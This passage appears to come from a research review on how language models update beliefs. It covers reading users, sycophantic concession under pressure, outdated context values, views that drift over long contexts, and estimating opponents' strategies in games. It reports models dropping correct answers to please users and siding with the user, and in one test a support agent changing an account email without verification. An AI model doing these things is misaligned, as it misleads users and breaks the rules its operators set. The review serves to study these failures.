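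The measure also penalises a model for putting all its probability on its best guess. Suppose the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A model with no information that gives each rating 0.2 is at a distance of 0.2. A model that puts all its probability on three stars, the most likely rating, is at a distance of 0.6. So the larger models may have been worse at expressing uncertainty but no worse at predicting viewers' ratings.

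A separate test provides better evidence that models fail to use what they infer. Some models' forecasts improved when the researchers added the model's own guess about the viewer's type to the question. The guess contained no new evidence, so these models must have had useful information that they weren't using.

The same thing happened in a medical task, where patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis they had found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80. Yet their judgments of urgency hardly improved as they learned more. Several of them did better when the question named the inferred style. An assistant could likewise recognise that a partner habitually exaggerates and still take their next claim at face value.

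Even when patients were accurate, the models classed between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. This could be reasonable, because missing an emergency is worse than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. But caution can't explain why the larger models also tended to class cases that needed observation as routine.

### Taking the user's side

For the remaining task, the researchers took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They split each post into pieces and gave the model the pieces in order. In the passive version, the model read the pieces with neutral acknowledgements in between. In the active version, a second copy of the model played the poster and told the story in its own words, while the first copy replied. After each piece, the researchers asked the first copy whether the poster was at fault, but did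 not leave the question in the conversation.

Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were talking to the poster. The difference was largest early on, when most of the information was background, and the larger models partly corrected it as they received more facts. Talking to the poster increased the error when the poster was at fault and reduced it when the poster wasn't, so most models' average error barely changed when both kinds of case were weighted equally.

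One poster worked at a brewery and took damaged cans home although the boss had forbidden it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model first put the probability that the poster was at fault at 0.44 and ended at 0.06, even though the poster had admitted doing it once or twice a week. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 1.0 to 0.0 after the first piece of the story, stayed there for two more, and then rose through 0.5 to 1.0 as the poster admitted more. It reached the right verdict, but a Bayesian who was certain the poster was at fault would not become certain of the opposite after hearing some background.

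The models' own replies may explain part of the lean. When a poster apologised for texting someone late at night, the smallest Llama model told the poster they had done nothing wrong, and its estimate of the probability that the poster was at fault fell from 0.46 to 0.25 by the end of the conversation. That reassurance stayed in the context, where the model could treat it as evidence. A researcher could test this by deleting the reassurance from the transcript and asking the model again.

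This change in the answer looks more like a bad update than a good reading of the user, because a user's feelings of guilt can be a sensible reason to comfort them but not to change the answer about who was at fault. However, in the active version the model was also instructed to hold a conversation instead of just answering A or B, which may have caused some of the difference. Only 14 of the 100 posters were at fault, so the results for those cases rest on a small sample.

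In the medical task, conversation lowered the probability of the correct urgency level by 0.05 to 0.17 for five of the seven models. The two largest showed no clear difference.

### Keeping a belief, revising it and ignoring noise

It is hard to say exactly how much a Reddit story should change a verdict. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program can compute the correct belief after every turn. In one of its two tasks, Rule Discovery, the model gets a list of possible rules about triples of numbers. Each turn reveals whether a triple fits the hidden rule, and the model has to list every rule that remains possible. In the other task, Circuit Diagnosis, the model uses instrument readings to narrow down the faults in a circuit.

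For example, suppose there are three possible rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is above 10, or they are all even.

| Turn | New information | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 fits | Ascending, sum above 10, all even |
| 2 | 3, 8, 1 doesn't fit | Ascending, all even |
| 3 | 1, 5, 9 doesn't fit | All even |
| 4 | 4, 8, 10 fits | All even |
| 5 | Correction: 1, 5, 9 does fit | Ascending |
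| 6 | 2, 5, 7 fits, and "a leading expert is sure the rule is all even" | Ascending |

This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form. Each candidate rule gives each result a probability of 1 or 0, so one conflicting result eliminates a rule, and the remaining rules keep their relative probabilities.

Turn 4 adds nothing new. If the model changes its list there, it has failed to keep a belief, which Xu and colleagues call a Failed Stay. At turn 5 the model should bring back a rule it had eliminated and drop the one it had accepted. If it doesn't, that is a Failed Update. The expert's opinion at turn 6 is noise, because only the results count in this task. If the model gives the right list without the opinion but a wrong one with it, that is a Failed Isolation. The benchmark tests for the three failures in separate sets of episodes.

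Xu and colleagues ran every episode several times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. Under this rule, a model that goes wrong in one run out of five would fail 49% of episodes over three independent runs. The Rule Discovery rates below therefore show how often a model is unreliable and overstate how often a single answer is wrong.

| Model | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
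|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Same, trained on circuits | 42% | 74% | 57% |
| Same, trained on rules | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Same, told how to track beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Same, trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Same, trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The strict rule particularly affects Failed Isolation. If a model made random errors in a fifth of its runs and the noise had no effect on it, it would be right without the noise and wrong with it in 16% of pairs. Over three pairs, the failure rate would be 41%. But random errors can't explain why some kinds of noise did more harm than others. Appeals to authority did the most harm, usually followed by praise and agreement, while time pressure and emotional appeals did less.

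The untrained models also became more likely to abandon a correct belief as redundant turns accumulated, and they mishandled corrections more often when these came long after the original mistake.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers asked the models to rank all the candidates. In many failures, the correct candidate had dropped down the ranking, which suggests that the model's estimate had changed for no good reason. In others, the model ranked a candidate first but left it out of its list of possible ones. We shouldn't count this as an update, because the model failed to report its estimate. Both findings depend on verbal reports, so they don't directly show what the activations contained.

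Giving some weight to an expert's opinion would often be reasonable outside this benchmark. It is harder to justify for the version of Qwen3.5-9B that was explicitly told to ignore everything except the formal evidence, and that version still had a Failed Isolation in 81% of episodes. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model that learns to filter out social signals too thoroughly may become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

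Training worked much better than instructions. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward was the number of candidates in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. For example, a model that answered "ascending, all even" at turn 5 would get a reward of one half. Training cut failure rates by 70.9% on average and hardly changed scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. It also made the models better at ignoring noise, although no training example contained any. The improvement carried over from one task to the other.

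The researchers then tried steering the untrained model. They took cases where the trained model was right and the untrained one was wrong, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and added it to the untrained model's activations. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average across the two tasks. They chose the layer and strength of the steering on the same Rule Discovery examples they used to evaluate it, then kept those settings for Circuit Diagnosis, so the improvement on Circuit Diagnosis is the fairer test.

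These figures come from two small models. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus also made substantial errors in a pilot test on 135 noisy episodes, but stronger models now exist.

### When the old value wins

A correction can fail even when the model has registered it. Suppose the assistant learns that one of the partner's two wrong answers was right. The record is now nine correct answers out of ten, and the estimate should rise from 0.75 to 0.83. But the words "wrong answer" are still in the transcript, and the model has to put the correction ahead of them each time it reads them.

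In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using facts that a user or a log updates repeatedly, such as a preferred way of learning. In a simple version of the task, Qwen2.5-7B got the current value wrong 333 times, and 331 of those answers were older values of the same fact. Equally long prompts without updates caused almost no errors, so length alone wasn't the problem.

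When a model gave an old value, a linear probe could usually still read the current one. The probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with only 3% to 6% after the researchers shuffled the labels. The models also attended more to old values than to the current one. When Guo and colleagues redirected that attention, they corrected most of the errors in four model families without changing any weights. The current value was therefore available, but the models failed to select it.

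Their mathematical explanation is that old values can together get more attention than the current one because there are more of them. Suppose the model copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention, and the current value gets five times as much attention as each old one. With k old values, the probability of copying the current value is 5/(5 + k), which is 83% with one old value and 7% with 64.

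Some apparent errors probably arose because the dialogues were ambiguous. In the first version, someone mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question, and Qwen answered with it at least 75% of the time. A user who brings up an old preference may well be returning to it. When the researchers marked the mention as historical, the rate fell to 25.5%. The remaining errors are harder to excuse, because the user had explicitly said that the preference was out of date.

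Newer models handle the simple version well. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an outdated value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. But newer models still failed on long operational logs, where each of 2,048 entries moved items around and the model had to work out where they ended up. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were answers that ran out of space. Both got all 40 right when the researchers gave them the final state. These models are much more recent than most others in this section. The logs also differ from the preference dialogues because the model has to compute the current state rather than look it up.

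### Views that shift as the context grows

So far, a program or a vote has supplied the correct answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* studies moral and political views, where it is much harder to say what a good update is. The researchers asked models for their views, gave them something to do, and then asked again. To measure stated views, they had the models choose between two positions. To measure behaviour, they gave the models a situation or a set of software tools, such as a border-control system with options to approve or deny an application, and had GPT-5-mini judge which position each decision implied.

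In the first group of experiments, models debated safety-related requests and moral dilemmas with another model, or the other model tried to persuade them over ten rounds. In the second, they read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did research on the web, and nobody tried to persuade them. The table shows how often their positions changed.

| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated view | Reading: behaviour |
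|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

GPT-5 changed its stated views in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. Reading had the largest effect on Grok 4, at 27.2%. Web research changed stated views less than reading did, possibly because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries. All these models are from 2025.

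When the researchers varied the length of the persuasion, stated views changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Asking an agent for its view after two rounds could therefore miss much of the eventual effect on what it does. Stated views and behaviour also can't both directly reflect one estimate, unless the threshold for acting differs from the threshold for saying something.

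Some of these shifts may have been good, since a strong argument about a moral dilemma gives a model a reason to reconsider. In the safety cases, one model was willing to answer a request and the other refused. Claude often refused, and the researchers suggest this made it more likely to convince its opponent that a request was harmful. Part of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been towards caution. The rates also include any changes that would have happened if the researchers had simply asked each question twice.

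The reading experiments look less like learning from evidence. In a smaller test, the researchers masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question before Grok 4 read the conservative texts. Its views still shifted in 90% of cases, the same as with the full text. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific information about the topic.

One explanation is that the model infers from a long conservative book what sort of answer would fit the conversation. The instructions encouraged this by asking for a summary that captured the spirit of the document. If so, the model has learned about its role rather than about gun control. That inference could be reasonable if the user wants to explore an author's point of view, but mistaken if the user then asks for the model's own advice. A researcher could distinguish these cases by asking for the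 author's answer and the model's answer separately. *BeliefShift* draws a related distinction between revision and drift, and proposes the Evidence Sensitivity Index to measure it.

### Correction and pressure

A user who disagrees with the model may be correcting a mistake or making one. Many studies report only how often models give up a right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both this and how often models accept a correction. They first asked each model exam questions several times and kept the questions it answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. A scripted user then pushed the model towards a wrong answer if it had been right, and towards the right answer if it had been wrong.

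They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general tendency to say yes. Let H be how often the model concedes when the user is right, and F how often it concedes when the user is wrong. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination between right and wrong users. A negative c means that the model concedes readily to everyone, and a positive c means that it resists everyone. Three imaginary assistants illustrate the difference:

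| Assistant | Concedes when the user is right | Concedes when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 98% | 90% | 0.77 | −1.67 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 2% | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The stubborn assistant gives up far fewer correct answers than the compliant one, but it is no better at telling when the user is right.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best. Their d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8, and they conceded to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 and conceded to a wrong user in 53% to 97%, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B conceded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. A neutral request to double-check changed only 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure caused these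 concessions.

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama conceded more often than Ministral 3B. In another comparison of six models, however, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found extreme compliance in the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B. The GPT-6 results are the most relevant to current systems.

A citation made five of the seven models more willing to concede than plain disagreement did. It also reduced d′ for four models, even though the user cited a real, well-known textbook when right and an invented one when wrong. A model that recognised the real books should have been better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often to stronger statements. Models were almost always most likely to concede at the first challenge.

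It can be rational to become less confident when someone disagrees. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After an objection, the probability that it was right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.08), or 50%. It should seriously doubt its answer and check again. How far it should revise its view depends on its initial confidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* turns this into a norm that a model, however deferential overall, shouldn't defer more often when it is more confident. By this standard, a model that concedes almost every time isn't using its confidence.

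But a model can concede without changing its estimate. Most of the scripted messages ended by asking the model to switch to the user's preferred answer, so it could concede just by following that request. Basta and colleagues also tried telling models to change an answer only if the change still seemed right after reconsidering the question. For Llama and GPT-6 Luna, this instruction mainly reduced their willingness to concede. Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections from such users also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more resistant to right and wrong users alike, and its d′ didn't improve.

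In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never changed it without verification in 960 conversations each. One of them was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3B broke the rule mostly when the user claimed authority, doing so in 36% of those conversations.

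The two experiments differ in whether the model had to act, but also in that the support agents had a clear rule and a system message that settled the matter. We therefore can't tell from Llama's behaviour whether it believed the users in the first experiment or humoured them. A researcher could test this by waiting until Llama conceded a point and then giving it a new task whose result depended on the disputed answer, without asking it to agree with anyone.

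## Estimates of an opponent's strategy in repeated games

In a repeated game, the model chooses moves without being asked to agree with anything, and the rules set the payoff for each outcome. The experimenter also sets the opponent's strategy, and so can compare the model's estimate of that strategy with the actual strategy, and the model's move with the best move given that estimate.

### From the record to the payoff

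Suppose a model plays a repeated game against an opponent who chooses A or B in each round. The opponent is one of two types, which are equally likely at the start. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63, as in one of the prompts that Sobotka and colleagues used. The model wins a point if it chooses the same letter as the opponent and loses a point otherwise. In the first eight rounds, the opponent plays A five times and B three times.

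Each A adds log(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, to the log odds of type 2, and each B subtracts 0.67. The total is 2.06, so a Bayesian would assign probability 0.89 to the opponent being type 2. The probability of another A is then 0.89 × 0.63 + 0.11 × 0.28, or 0.59. The best response is to play A, with an expected payoff of 0.59 − 0.41, or 0.18 points.

A good payoff is weak evidence about the earlier steps. Over fifty rounds, a player who always chose A would win 13 points on average against type 2 without estimating anything, but would lose 22 against type 1. A player who copied the opponent's previous move would win about 3 points against type 2 and about 10 against type 1, so even success against both types doesn't require an estimate. A player who chose at random would score 10 or more by luck in about one match in ten. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) describes a win rate as a mixture of pattern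 recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck, and scores models on their forecasts instead.

### When scores and forecasts disagree

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), language models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust and ten human participants took 5.4, although the paper's introduction gives the opposite ranking.

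None of this shows that the models estimated anything about their opponents. Tit-for-tat, one of the best classical strategies, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. If a cooperative opponent starts to defect, tit-for-tat responds one round later, which is faster than either the model or the people. Singh and colleagues didn't ask the models for forecasts, so we can't tell whether the models did more than react.

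In one experiment in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast an opponent's choices. The model played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and an algorithm played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. They tested three models with and without a request to predict the employer's choice before each move, and the request raised all three models' payoffs. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance and DeepSeek no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4.

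Better forecasts can't explain Gemini's gain. The groups of models and people that changed their choice more often also earned more, so the request may have helped by making the models less repetitive and harder to predict.

The same study has better evidence that a model adapts to its opponent. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned zero, one or two levels deep about the other player. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than human participants. A single fixed habit could not easily produce this pattern. But the researchers inferred the depth by fitting psychological models to GPT-5's choices, and a good fit shows only that the choices resemble those of a player who reasons this way.

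Older models sometimes predicted an opponent's moves well but still played badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, had open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B predicted this move correctly 97% of the time. A win scored 1 point and a loss −1. If the model had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen 0.05 points per round short of a perfect score. It actually fell 0.97 short, about the same as random play.

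In rock-paper-scissors, random play is a sound defence against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it makes no sense against one who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. Llama 2 is now far behind current models, but its results show why testing forecasts alone isn't enough either.

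In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargain over a price 20 times, with a record of earlier negotiations in context. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The model may have learned nothing about its opponent or learned something and not used it, and it is harder to tell which in a negotiation.

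Liu and colleagues improved the results by separating the two steps, following an old method called fictitious play. In a simple game, the player first sets the probability of each opponent action to its frequency so far, which is k/(t−1) for an action seen k times in t−1 rounds. The player then chooses a response that does well against those probabilities. Exact sentences rarely recur in a negotiation, so the researchers had a language model read the record, summarise the opponent's habits and play the opponent in simulated negotiations. The agent tried several strategies there and used the one that did best.

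The improvement suggests that the agent wasn't using some of the information in the record, although simulating the next few turns might help even with a poor model of the opponent. The researchers also told the simulated opponent to favour the agent whenever it was unsure how the real one would respond, because a deliberately over-optimistic forecast can help a player by encouraging it to explore.

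### Reading the estimate just before the move

Payoffs and forecasts can both be misleading, so Sobotka and colleagues looked in the models' activations for their estimates of the opponent's strategy. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. All three are open models that are now well behind the best systems.

In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between A and B, and a table lists the payoffs for each combination. The opponent chooses with fixed probabilities, which the model isn't told. In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one hidden card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each player says a word related to it, and the group then votes on who doesn't know it.

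The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, because information has to be present there to affect the next token. They got the verbal reports by adding a question to the same text, such as what the opponent's probabilities were.

The probes were more accurate than the verbal reports for four of the five hidden quantities: the opponent's action probabilities, the opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone). The reports were more accurate for the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout based on word embeddings instead of a trained probe. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on many games with known answers and the models got no such practice before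 reporting.

A probe could also succeed by computing the estimate itself. The activations contain the opponent's moves, so a probe that counts the A moves can estimate how often the opponent plays A even if the model never did. To check this, the researchers trained a linear predictor as a control, using the raw record of moves and payoffs without the activations. It estimated the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe did, so the probe's success on this quantity is weak evidence that the model had formed an estimate.

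The control was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probe was well above chance. A linear predictor fails here because the meaning of the record depends on the two candidate strategies, which change from game to game. Five As in eight rounds favour type 2 if type 2 plays A more often, but they favour type 1 if we swap the two strategies. A predictor that adds a fixed amount for every A can't be right in both games. The model must therefore have compared the record with the candidates before the probe read the activations. This is the study's best evidence that the model computes an estimate of its opponent, though the researchers ran the control only on Llama in the matrix games.

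The estimates got worse when the model had to combine more steps:

| What distinguishes the two types | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|
| How often they play A | Above 75% for the larger models |
| How often they play A in blue rounds and in red rounds | Below 65% |
| Their payoffs, from which the model has to work out their strategies | About the same or lower, sometimes near chance |

A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's simplicity probably didn't cause it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can reason in writing before they answer, did better on verbal reports with coloured rounds than without them. The second colour gives them more evidence, and written reasoning probably helps them combine it.

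Llama played best in the condition where the probes were least accurate. There, the types differed by their payoffs, and Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in either easier condition. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have chosen its moves directly from the record and the payoffs, without working out the type.

### How the estimate changes during a game

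If an opponent's strategy never changes, every past move is equally informative. But probes trained on Llama's activations at round 15 learned to recover the opponent's first and most recent moves fastest, and needed more training to recover the ones in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues compare this with the primacy and recency effects in human memory. They warn that an opponent could cooperate at the beginning, exploit the model in the middle and cooperate again near the end with little penalty.

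That would work only if the middle moves also counted for less in the estimate. The researchers measured how easily a probe could find each move, not how much each move affected the estimate. They could test the warning directly by changing one move at a time in the record and reading the estimate of the opponent's type again.

They also computed the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which is the correlation between changes in the estimates and the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. The coefficient for the probe readings fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the poker and Chameleon games. Llama's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

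Part of the decline may come from the probes. If the opponent in the earlier example is type 2, a Bayesian's log odds rise by about 0.26 per round on average, so the odds should be roughly 50 to 1 after 15 rounds. A well-calibrated probe that is right three-quarters of the time should not give average odds much above 3 to 1, so its readings would level off even if the network's own estimate kept rising. But the verbal reports also became less coherent, including those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although more slowly for these two models.

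### From the estimate to the move

Llama's activations provide weak evidence that the model estimates its opponent's type before choosing a move. The opponent's type becomes much easier to decode from the activations around layer 30, and the model's next move becomes easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. We would expect this order if the model used the estimate to choose its move, but the order doesn't show that the model did so.

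To test whether the estimate affects the models' choices, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations, which pushed the estimate towards a different opponent strategy. They then compared the steered model's choices with those the same model made against an opponent who actually used that strategy. In the matrix games, steering moved the model's choices closer to those in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near chance. In The Chameleon, steering had no clear effect, probably because the steering vector came from the cruder readout.

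So the representation the probe found has a small influence on the models' choices in matrix games. The models may make little use of what they have inferred, or they may rely on a richer representation that the probe only partly captured.

The researchers then calculated what the models would have earned by choosing the best response to the decoded estimate. In about 95% of matrix games, this was more than the models' own play earned. That percentage includes tiny gains, because the comparison is between a definite choice and the model's probabilities for each action. A model that gives the best action a probability of 99% would still earn slightly more by always choosing it. The overall result was the same when the researchers used the model's single most likely action instead of its probabilities.

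It is unclear whether the lost payoff had anything to do with the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues drew every payoff at random between 0 and 10, and in half of such games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, action B yields 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so a model can play that game perfectly without knowing anything about its opponent.

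We can calculate the average payoff of a player this ignorant. The table shows how much of the gap between the payoff of random choice and the best possible payoff each way of playing closes. The third row follows from how the researchers drew the payoffs and strategies, and the other rows come from their results for Llama.

| Way of playing | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0% |
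| Llama's own play | 34% |
| Choosing the action with the higher average payoff and ignoring the opponent | 87% |
| Best response to the decoded estimate | 98% |
| Best response to the true strategy | 100% |

Using the decoded estimate takes a player from 87% to 98%. But a player who knew nothing about the opponent could have made about four-fifths of the gain that Llama missed. Most of Llama's poor play therefore looks like a failure to use the payoff table, and a smaller part could come from failing to use its estimate.

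One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response to its decoded estimate, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference for A remained when the researchers reversed the order of the actions. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

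Newer models have less trouble with the last step. For GPT-5.4 mini, responding optimally to its own verbal report would have raised the payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly lost the letter bias, and Claude often wrote an estimate of the opponent in its reasoning before choosing an action. Outside researchers can't probe these models in the same way because they don't have access to the activations.

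### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

An opponent with fixed probabilities doesn't react to the model's choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used opponents that learn, in a two-action game of hide-and-seek. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same action and loses a point otherwise, and the hider gets the opposite score. The model plays one role against a learning algorithm for 50 rounds.

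Some of the algorithms follow simple rules, such as repeating a winning action and switching after a loss. Others are named after theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. The simplest of these, ToM0, learns how often the model chooses each action. ToM1 and ToM2 assume that the model is also learning about them. Since the researchers know how these opponents update, they can calculate before every round the probability q that the opponent chooses action 1 and the probability b that the opponent assigns to the model choosing action 1.

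This lets them score the model's payoff, its forecast of q and its report of b separately. A more accurate forecast can lead to a worse choice, because the best action depends only on whether q is above or below one half. Suppose q is 0.6 and the model is the seeker. A forecast of 0.95 leads to the right action with a squared error of 0.12, while a forecast of 0.49 leads to the wrong action with a squared error of only 0.01. A model might also forecast the opponent's moves from a pattern in them, without any estimate of what the opponent believes.

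The scores diverged in practice. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on past games to state the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before choosing. The fine-tuned model earned higher payoffs against ToM2 in both roles. But on six fixed records of play, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5. Its reports of b were also less accurate than that constant answer.

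Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. One version of the model won 38 points per match as seeker against the opponent that repeats winning actions, but only 1 point against ToM2, so it had probably learned to exploit the first opponent's habit. Another version was trained partly on the accuracy of its forecasts. Its stated forecast, best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time, so it carried out the later steps correctly, but its forecasts were worse than always forecasting 0.5.

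Training on q alone worked better, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent. The model's forecast error was 0.012 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Leaving the description out of half the later training examples cut the error on records without a description by 32%, compared with equally long training that always included it, but the forecasts for ToM0 got worse.

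Xie, Zhao and Wilson then tested whether GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had the same difficulty. When they gave it the exact update rules, 52 of its 54 forecasts were within 0.001 of the true value, so it could do the arithmetic. In a separate test without the rules, its reports of b had an error of 0.027, about twice the error of always answering 0.5.

Correct beliefs made a large difference to GPT-5.4's choices. It chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it worked from its own report of b, and in 52 when it was given the true b. Its choices were also much better with the true values than with values taken from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt.

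Once b is known, however, GPT-5.4 could choose an action with a simple rule. A hider who expects the seeker to choose action 1 will tend to choose action 0, so the seeker should choose 0 as well. Inferring b from a record of moves is much harder, especially when the model doesn't know what kind of opponent it faces, and several kinds of opponent may fit the same ten rounds.

The record contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from it. A predictor trained on other matches with the same family of opponents had a forecast error of 0.019 on these records, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. Part of that advantage came from a better prior, because the predictor had already learned what to expect from such opponents, while GPT-5.4 had only the record. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how well GPT-5.4 updated from its own prior.

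Asking a model to state its estimate can also change how it plays. Requesting a strategy, a forecast and a best reply before each move raised GPT-5.4's payoff as a hider against ToM2 by 9 points per match. Against the opponent that repeats winning actions, the same kind of request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, though the runs with and without the request also differed in other ways. Results from studies that ask for an estimate in every round may therefore not apply to a model that chooses its moves without stating one.

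### Estimates inside a reasoning trace

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about the next move. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters show how its estimate and its choice develop as it reasons.

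The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents: tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and a grim opponent that cooperates until the model defects once and then defects forever. The table shows where in the reasoning the estimate typically stopped changing, and how well the model did by the end of the reasoning.

| Opponent | Estimate settles after | Opponent identified correctly | Probability of the best move |
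|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% of the text | 96% | 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 26% | 0.87 |
| Grim | 82% | 21% | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 51% | 0.35 |

The choice of move typically settled only after 98% of the text. For all five opponents, changes in the estimate during the reasoning also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. This fits a model that first estimates its opponent's strategy and then chooses a move. But the order may partly reflect the instructions in the prompt, which told the model to think about what the opponent was likely to do and which action would serve it best, in that order, and to give its move on the last line.

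The model also played well against the random opponent without a correct estimate of its strategy. It identified this opponent only a quarter of the time but usually made the best move, because defecting is the best response to random play and the model tends to defect when it is unsure. The same tendency makes its play worse against tit-for-tat, where lasting cooperation yields a higher payoff. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning lowered the probability of the best move from 0.71 to 0.35.

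In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong opponent, the right one had appeared earlier in the model's reasoning. In one round, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed close to 1 for more than fifteen sentences, until the model returned to an old defection in the record and abandoned that answer.

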